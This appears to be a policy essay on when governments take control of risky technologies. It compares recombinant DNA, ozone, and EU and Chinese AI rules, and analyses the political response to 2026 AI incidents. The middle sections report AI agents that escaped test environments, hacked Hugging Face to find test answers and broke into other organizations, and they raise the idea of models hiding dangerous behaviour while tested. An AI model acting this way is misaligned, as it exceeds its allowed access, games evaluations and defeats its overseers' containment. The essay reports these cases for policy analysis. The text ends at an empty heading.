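Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually to copy it inside a bacterium. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method for making recombinant DNA that was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

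In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers admitted that they were judging a potential risk and had almost no data. Their moratorium had no legal force, so it was not state control, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

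About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment that was stricter for riskier experiments. The containment was both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. The organizers deliberately limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

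The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. The NIH could enforce them only by withdrawing funding. Other federal funding agencies adopted similar rules, but private companies could ignore them. These included Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, which had opened eleven weeks before the guidelines came out.

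Even scientists funded by the NIH didn't always follow its rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They later said they had destroyed the results.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called for a halt to the riskier experiments in July 1976 and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study the question. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that made the guidelines, with some additions, legally binding on every laboratory in the city.

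Congress considered doing the same for the whole country. Members introduced more than a dozen bills, and one from Senator Edward Kennedy would have set up a national commission to license laboratories, including private ones. Many biologists who had accepted the guidelines fought the bills. New evidence also suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive in the gut and would be very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. Kennedy dropped his bill in September 1977, and none of the others passed. The NIH began relaxing its rules the following year.

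The risks of recombinant DNA were about as uncertain as they could be in 1974, yet the government had rules in place within two years. Several things made this easier. The warning came from the scientists who understood the technique best, so it was hard to dismiss as ignorant. They were also asking for restrictions on themselves, which removed most doubts about whether the rules were legitimate. Almost no industry had formed around the technique, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants without a new law. Containment also let most of the research continue, so scientists who accepted the rules lost some months but did not have to give up their careers.

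The danger now looks much smaller than it did to Berg's group. James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. The fairest criticism is that the rules delayed useful research for a few years to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened. But officials loosened the rules as the evidence came in, which is how Parson thinks early controls should work. A detailed federal statute would have been harder to loosen.

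### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals that don't burn and aren't very toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory of what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

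The United States acted on the theory alone. In 1978 it banned CFCs in most spray cans, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone that they had caused. Spray cans could use other gases, or a hand pump, at little or no extra cost. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such easy alternative, and regulators left them alone. The danger and the scientific evidence were the same for both uses, and some of the same companies made the chemicals, so the availability of a substitute probably explains much of the difference. (Spray cans were also more frivolous, which can't have helped them.)

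In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer. It committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in the chemicals that deplete ozone. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Existing computer models had not predicted this "ozone hole".

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists did not yet agree on what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which casts doubt on the idea that the hole led to the treaty. Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed air currents or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were still flying through the hole when the diplomats met, and the measurements that pointed clearly to chlorine became public only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote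 in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators had kept the hole out of the talks because nobody could explain it.

Benedick knew what was said in the negotiations, but the ozone hole could still have influenced people outside them. Satellite images of it were on television, and the failure of the models made reassuring forecasts harder to believe. This likely affected the ministers who instructed the diplomats. The hole probably made an agreement more urgent without supplying the scientific case for it.

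The Montreal Protocol froze the use of CFCs in rich countries at the 1986 level and required them to cut it in half by 1999. Poorer countries got ten extra years. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. Once the cause of the ozone hole was clear, governments tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 to bring that forward to 1996. The protocol is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

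In 1987, most uses of CFCs had no substitute. DuPont, which made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back that work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said replacements could be ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay more for them. The prospect of regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made regulation affordable. If governments had waited for finished substitutes before acting, they might have waited a long time.

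That year the American industry, which had opposed any limits, also accepted a cap on growth. It had already lost the market for spray cans, while its European competitors had not, so a treaty that bound everyone was better for it than another rule that bound only Americans. Such a rule was a real possibility, because a 1977 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate anything that might reasonably be expected to endanger the ozone layer, and a lawsuit had forced the agency to set a date for deciding whether to do so. DuPont may also have hoped to sell the more expensive replacements. It did not agree to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after a further scientific report.

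Whether governments acted before a crisis depends on which harm they were trying to prevent. When they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the ozone layer was already damaged, but nobody could identify a person whose skin cancer the damage had caused. Officials mainly wanted to prevent these cancers, so the protocol is a reasonable example of control before a crisis.

### The European Union's AI Act

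The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Legislators worked out most of the duties on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release had made the abilities of such models widely known. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace those duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European startups.

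The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two sets of duties. Every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. The AI Act presumes a model is in the advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so the European law should cover many models the Californian one misses.

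Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk by what their models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. They must report within two days any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, but Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

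Only part of the act was enforceable in early December 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, had postponed the rest, according to the National Law Review.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as unfair social scoring | Enforceable |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 |
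| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labeling deepfakes | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

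The EU delayed the AI rules that had the most evidence behind them. Automated systems had already hurt people before 2021. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority used an algorithm to pick out families for fraud checks and wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, a scandal that brought down the government. The duties on advanced models mostly concern disasters that have not happened, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay did not change the Commission's powers over such models.

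The official reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Politics may also have contributed. The postponed rules would burden thousands of European companies and public bodies, while the duties on advanced models fall on a few mostly American companies. Under Olson's theory, the smaller group should resist more successfully, but these companies have less influence in Brussels than in Washington.

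### What Brussels can stop

A company can release a model in Europe without a licence or other prior approval from the European Commission. *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can face a fine. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission help page, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The same page describes technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step.

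The power is weaker before a model is on the market, because the act exempts research and testing at that stage. Incidents at two AI companies soon gave the exemption its first big test. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argued that the exemption means the act does not cover testing.

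They may be right about unreleased models. But one of the two OpenAI models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If it was already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had a continuing duty to reduce the model's risks and that the exemption no longer applied. No court has ruled on this.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

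The EU can therefore make it expensive to sell a dangerous model to Europeans, but it has no direct way to stop an American company from training one in the United States and using it only internally. Some of the most worrying systems are likely to appear first inside companies.

### China's approval of chatbots

China imposed stronger controls sooner. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhang and colleagues explain that a provider whose model could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to register it and pass a security assessment before release. This covers almost any popular chatbot. These requirements are close to licensing on the ladder of control.

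To pass, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable. A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, from political content to unfair commercial practices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and they recommend adding mandatory tests for catastrophic risks. A model that declines to discuss politics could presumably pass even if it were very good at helping someone design a virus.

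China therefore acted early against political and social harms from chatbots, but much less so against the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers. Officials have considered those catastrophes too. A non-binding framework, first published in 2024, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and a national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

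Uncertainty hindered China's 2023 rules less than it would hinder rules to prevent a catastrophe. Officials already knew which content they wanted to keep off the internet and had been controlling it for decades. They also already had a regulator with the necessary powers and a registry for recommendation algorithms. They still softened some duties after companies and academics commented on a draft, and exempted models not offered to the public in China.

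By late 2026, Chinese officials were promising more. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, then called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). On 3 November the commission again promised faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation, though a second promise three months after the first is not strong evidence that a law is close. China still had no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

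*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

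The essay matters because the journal speaks for the party's leadership, but it's easy to read too much into it, since the warning is one sentence in a long piece that spends more time on gaps between rich and poor countries and on foreign export controls. The essay also came after the summer's incidents. On 24 July the journal's website had published a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) began by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened, blamed America's lax approach to safety, and insisted that the answer was not to refuse to develop AI.

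Beijing could probably stop more at home than its AI rules require. According to an article in the Cairo Review, it can steer a company without seizing it, through means such as party channels, cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The article also argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make Chinese laboratories competitive, so the government has good reason to hold back. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and Beijing could not recall copies already downloaded abroad. Neither China nor the EU can switch off a model in California. The United States did something close to that in June, though it has no comparable AI law.

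### Comparing the five cases

The table gives rough judgments of how strong each obstacle was when the state acted. Someone who knows a case well could dispute several of them.

| Case | Low salience | Uncertainty about harms | Industry opposition | Missing legal authority | Legitimacy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Absent | Weak for bombs, strong for civilian uses | Weak | Weak; the government owned the plants | Weak |
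| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Weak among scientists | Strong | Almost absent | Absent for NIH grants, strong for private companies | Weak; scientists asked for rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Weak | Moderate | Moderate and falling | Weak | Weak |
| EU duties on advanced AI models | Weak after ChatGPT | Strong | Strong, but mostly foreign | Weak for sales, strong for testing | Weak |
| Chinese approval of chatbots | Weak | Weak for content, strong for catastrophes | Weak | Absent | Weak, as far as outsiders can tell |

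Of the explanations for delay, uncertainty is the least sufficient on its own. The NIH guidelines and the European duties were adopted when uncertainty was high, and neither the cause of the ozone hole nor the cost of replacing CFCs was settled in 1987. Governments seem able to act under a lot of uncertainty if the control is cheap at first or easy to change.

The low-salience explanation fits these cases better, since the people who had to act knew about each of these technologies. The recombinant DNA case suggests that a government agency can act without the whole public paying attention. It was enough that the NIH and the scientists it funded were worried, though Congress never passed a national law.

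Legal authority was available in some form in every case, partly because the list includes only governments that acted, and a government that never gets authority can't act. The limits of each authority are more informative. The NIH guidelines applied only to recipients of NIH grants, and the European act may not apply inside the testing laboratory.

Several conditions recur in these cases. One is a visible demonstration, such as the bomb, the ozone hole or ChatGPT, though the demonstration for recombinant DNA was visible mainly to biologists. Control was also easier when there were few producers, or when many producers depended on one source of money. Five companies controlled American CFC production, and thousands of American biologists relied on the NIH for funding. Where officials already had legal authority, they did not have to start with a new law.

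The remaining condition is the availability of a substitute, and spray cans are the clearest case. Biologists could likewise switch to weakened bacteria and carry on with nearly the same research. Frontier AI has the demonstration and the small number of producers, but a substitute is much harder to find, because the ability customers pay for, finding flaws in software, is also what makes the model dangerous.

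Five cases can't show that any of these conditions is necessary, let alone that all four together are enough. With four conditions and five obstacles but only five cases, several different combinations could fit. The selection problem also applies, because a state acted in all five. The cases aren't independent either, since the EU and China were both reacting to ChatGPT.

The United States had no federal limits on leaded gasoline until the 1970s, even though a single company sold the additive and engineers already knew in the 1920s that alcohol could do much the same job. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the new additive, and newspapers covered the deaths heavily. New York City and a few other places banned leaded gasoline for a time. The US Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925, and his committee of experts reported the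 following January that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The Surgeon General had no power to prohibit the fuel anyway, which fits the idea that existing authority matters. But the company belonged to General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, so industry opposition would explain the delay just as well.

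## What an AI incident can and cannot bring about

The deaths at the New Jersey refinery in 1924 were a warning shot, yet Americans kept burning leaded gasoline for decades. Many people who worry about AI still expect a warning shot to make governments take control in time. In August 2026, 19 House Democrats wrote that recent AI incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine" and that Congress had to act before a much larger catastrophe (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

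### The warning-shot argument

For a warning shot to bring control, five things have to be true:

1. A limited incident happens before any catastrophe.
2. The public and officials notice it.
3. They blame the technology.
4. A remedy is ready.
5. Someone with the power to adopt the remedy does so before attention fades.

Small accidents are much more common than large ones in most industries, which is a good reason to expect a small AI incident first. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, came seven years before the explosion at Chernobyl. But the first clear incident may itself be the catastrophe. By the time doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, thousands of pregnant women had taken it. Some AI dangers could be similar. An engineered virus that spreads easily might never cause a small outbreak, and a model that can tell when people are testing it might behave well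 until it was capable enough to do serious damage. Early warnings are more likely for clumsy failures than for dangers that spread by themselves or that a model conceals.

An AI incident may also leave nothing for the public to see. Anyone can film a crashed aircraft, but a model that breaks into a computer leaves only records, which the company that built the model may misread or keep to itself.

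Even when people notice an accident, they may not blame the technology, because nearly every accident involves a human mistake. American carmakers spent decades blaming crashes on bad drivers, and Congress did not pass a law on the safety of the cars themselves until 1966. However, blaming a careless company can still lead to a license requirement.

A finished draft of a law isn't enough to secure a remedy, because there may be several drafts, each with supporters who would rather have no law than one of the others.

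Finally, public attention can fade within months, as it did after the Uvalde shooting, and many people have to agree to pass a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

Each premise is plausible, but the argument fails if any one is false. Suppose an incident has happened and each of the other four steps has a 75 percent chance of succeeding, given the ones before it. The chance that the state takes control is then 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. Three incidents would raise it to about 68 percent if their outcomes were independent. They might not be, because the same president and Congress could reject control each time, and people may get used to incidents that hurt nobody.

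### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

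OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says that a research model the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world, which is a fair description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the attack injured nobody, and OpenAI said it did not affect its customers' data.

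OpenAI was slow to understand what its models were doing. One team saw some of the forbidden behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize what it meant. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident.

Casar and colleagues describe three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a test environment and hacked another organization, and say the company failed to detect them for months. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Both companies made their disclosures in the weeks after OpenAI's.

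People noticed the attack on Hugging Face. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, covered it for the German broadcaster DW the next day, using reports from three international news agencies. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and it detected the intrusion and chose to disclose it. If the models had broken into a small firm, the public might have learned of it much later.

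People disagreed about what to blame. OpenAI concluded that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which puts the blame largely on the technology. But its staff had chosen to turn the safeguards off, and Senator Josh Hawley called the test "reckless" in a letter to Sam Altman (LaCasse). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the attack proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender". Someone who draws that lesson is unlikely to want the government to license models.

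### July and August in Congress

Congress responded quickly, but only with bills and letters. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators rarely draft such a detailed bill in two days, so Lieu and Moran had probably started earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Lieu also justified the bill by citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June.

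On 10 August Casar and colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. All the signers belonged to the minority party, which could not schedule hearings itself. In November Casar was still calling for AI executives to testify.

The bill with the best prospects came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by Punchbowl News from late July, says that the three were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department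 a continuing power to seek injunctions, understandably, since it had switched off two models because of that department's order a few weeks earlier.

### The resignation

In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

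The warnings affected the Senate talks more than the hack seemed to. Gold (2026) wrote on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Gold's sources considered the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill the only one with a chance before 2027. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary ask them to prove they had done so. Stan reported that the draft included a provision to override state AI laws as well as the power to block unsafe models.

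LaCasse goes further than Gold and says that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. That is probably too strong. LaCasse relies on Gold's sources, and Gold describes a bill that was already being developed. The senators had been close to a proposal in July, and the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation gave the existing talks new urgency.

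The hack didn't start them either, as far as anyone can tell. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and the attack on Hugging Face involved neither.

The resignation moved senators more than a real attack did, perhaps partly because the attack was hard to picture. It happened between computers, the victim was a company most voters had never heard of, and explaining why it mattered took some technical knowledge. Coxon's warning was a single sentence about everyone dying, from someone who had given up a job over it. This suggests that an AI incident may need someone to explain it before it has much political effect, and that people who have worked in the industry are the most persuasive at doing so.

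The hack may also have made Coxon easier to believe. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning of risks up to human extinction, and Congress passed nothing in response. By that December, Congress had moved from urgency to a hands-off approach, according to Axios (2024). Coxon, by contrast, spoke seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also cited the hacks when they pressed for a vote on their own bill in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senators' statement in a letter that the incidents "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. Nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the hack from that of the resignation, but the resignation would probably have mattered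 less without the hack.

### Trump's answer and the stalemate

President Trump responded to the warnings on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland. He said "We can put guardrails," but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and added that "whoever wins with AI wins." The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call. He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June directive gives some support to that claim, although its legal basis was doubtful.

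Trump also wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would not stand in the way of AI. That is hard to reconcile with China's approval system for chatbots, or with its officials' promises since July to speed up an AI law.

Johnson's position was less clear. On 13 September he said AI needed "some guardrails", but on 15 September he said companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election, and Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI before leaving.

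The Senate talks were already in trouble. On 10 September, Gold reported that the bill had momentum, but a day later *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. AI was in the headlines on 15 September, but several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their regular policy lunch that day. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to approve a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought any larger bill would be impossible before the election, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

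*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the parties had no agreement and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The same day, Trump and six company leaders signed their voluntary accord at the White House. The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but it sets no date (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

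### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Two days later technology shares fell sharply, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm, and the electricity costs of data centers (Claims Journal, 2026, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, reprinted from Reuters). Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, named electricity costs as one of his priorities, though a law on electricity bills would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

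Trump remains president until January 2029, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects strong opposition from the administration. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, far more than the Democrats have. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would make a veto harder for the president. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a law is much more likely than people expect and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

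The new majority can investigate without the president's consent. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with the same power. In October, leading House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, chairs could compel answers. This could reveal an incident that a company had misread or kept quiet, though it would not give the state control of the technology.

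Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills by early December. Cruz's hope for the lame-duck session has a discouraging precedent from 2024, when Schumer and Johnson agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. After the election, Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year's work, according to Axios.

### California's two laws

In September, while Congress was deadlocked, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills. LaCasse explains that SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate independent organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither law includes the kill-switch requirement from the vetoed SB 1047.

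This is a low level of state control. It should produce better information about models and more trustworthy auditors, but it does not let the government decide which models people can use. The deadlines are also long for a technology that changes every few months.

The laws are weak evidence that the July incident led to control. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the attack, and Newsom had signed SB 53 in 2025 without any comparable incident. The summer's news may have made the new bills easier to pass, but California was already moving toward regulating AI.

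### Which premise failed

The table compares the warning-shot argument with what happened in 2026.

| Premise | Did it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| A limited incident comes before a catastrophe | Yes for hacking by AI agents; unknown for other dangers |
| The public and officials notice | Yes, though some incidents went undetected for months |
| They blame the technology | Partly; some blamed OpenAI's carelessness, and Trump called the wider danger a hoax |
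| A remedy is ready | Partly; there were several drafts but no agreement on one |
| Someone with power adopts it before attention fades | Not in Washington; in California only at a low level |

The argument failed mainly at the last step, adoption, and the lack of an agreed remedy made this more likely. People close to the events could explain the failure in several ways.

The simplest explanation, though it can't be the whole one, is that the incident did too little harm. It killed nobody, unlike the disasters that led to the drug law of 1938 and the takeover of airport screening. But the June directive had forced two models offline without any known disaster. That order needed only one cabinet secretary, while a law needs hundreds of legislators, and a larger disaster might have persuaded more of them. Solender points out that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly after crises,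 though one of Solender's examples, the $1.2 trillion infrastructure law of 2021, had little to do with the pandemic or the attack on the Capitol that preceded it.

Presidential opposition explains more. Roosevelt, Kennedy and Bush were willing to sign the laws of 1938, 1962 and 2001, while Trump publicly mocked the reason for a law before anyone had introduced the Senate bill. Congress can overcome a hostile president. In October 1972, three years after a fire on Ohio's polluted Cuyahoga River, it passed the Clean Water Act over Richard Nixon's veto, by 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. But majorities like that need broad agreement between the parties, and the senators working on AI had not agreed even among themselves. Trump never had to veto a bill, and his opposition did not end the talks by itself, since Thune and Cruz kept negotiating after his posts.

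The election calendar mattered in September, when the House was leaving for six weeks and senators had little time. It explains less about November and December. If the calendar had been the main obstacle, the talks should have revived after the election, but there was no sign of a law by early December. The calendar may still have had some effect, since Democrats will control every committee in January and so have little reason to compromise in December.

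Both Trump and Johnson cited competition with China. They may well believe the argument, but it works best against a moratorium, and the Senate draft proposed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Competition with China is therefore better understood as part of the president's opposition than as a separate cause.

The dispute over state laws began before the incident. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the same fight in June over the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that became the FRONTIER Act. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Many companies want federal rules that override state laws more than anything else in a bill, but for Democrats from states such as California, which had just passed stronger protections,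 such rules could mean a step backward. An incident makes both sides want to act, but it doesn't settle which level of government should.

Trump's opposition and the dispute over state laws together best explain the outcome. His opposition made a federal law unlikely, and the dispute, along with disagreement over how strict the rules should be, helps explain why no bill reached him. The low level of harm mattered because it left both obstacles in place. A deadly incident might have overcome Trump's resistance, but legislators would still have had to settle the question of state laws.

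The European Union, by comparison, already had an AI law when the incidents happened. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information about a month after OpenAI's disclosure. It might have sent them anyway, since its enforcement powers had only just taken effect. But it did not first need 60 votes for a new law, and an incident probably has the best chance of leading to control where officials can use powers they already have.

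The new Congress will probably make it easier to tell the American explanations apart. If Trump's opposition is the main obstacle, a bill could pass both chambers in 2027 and be vetoed. If the dispute over state laws is the main obstacle, Democrats and Republicans will keep failing to agree on a text, even after another incident. A Republican filibuster in the Senate would be harder to interpret, because the senators might be defending federal control over the states or deferring to the president.

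## What a visible jump in AI capability can bring about

The attack on Hugging Face led to bills that Congress did not pass. An announcement three months earlier had more effect on the government, though it involved no attack. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organizations. By early June President Trump had signed an executive order on government review of such models before release.

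This was a big change for Trump, who had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the one he revoked. The same party still controlled Congress and much of the industry still opposed binding rules, so the new model is the most likely reason for the change. The order's provisions on reviewing advanced models deal only with hacking, which fits that explanation.

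### Evidence without victims

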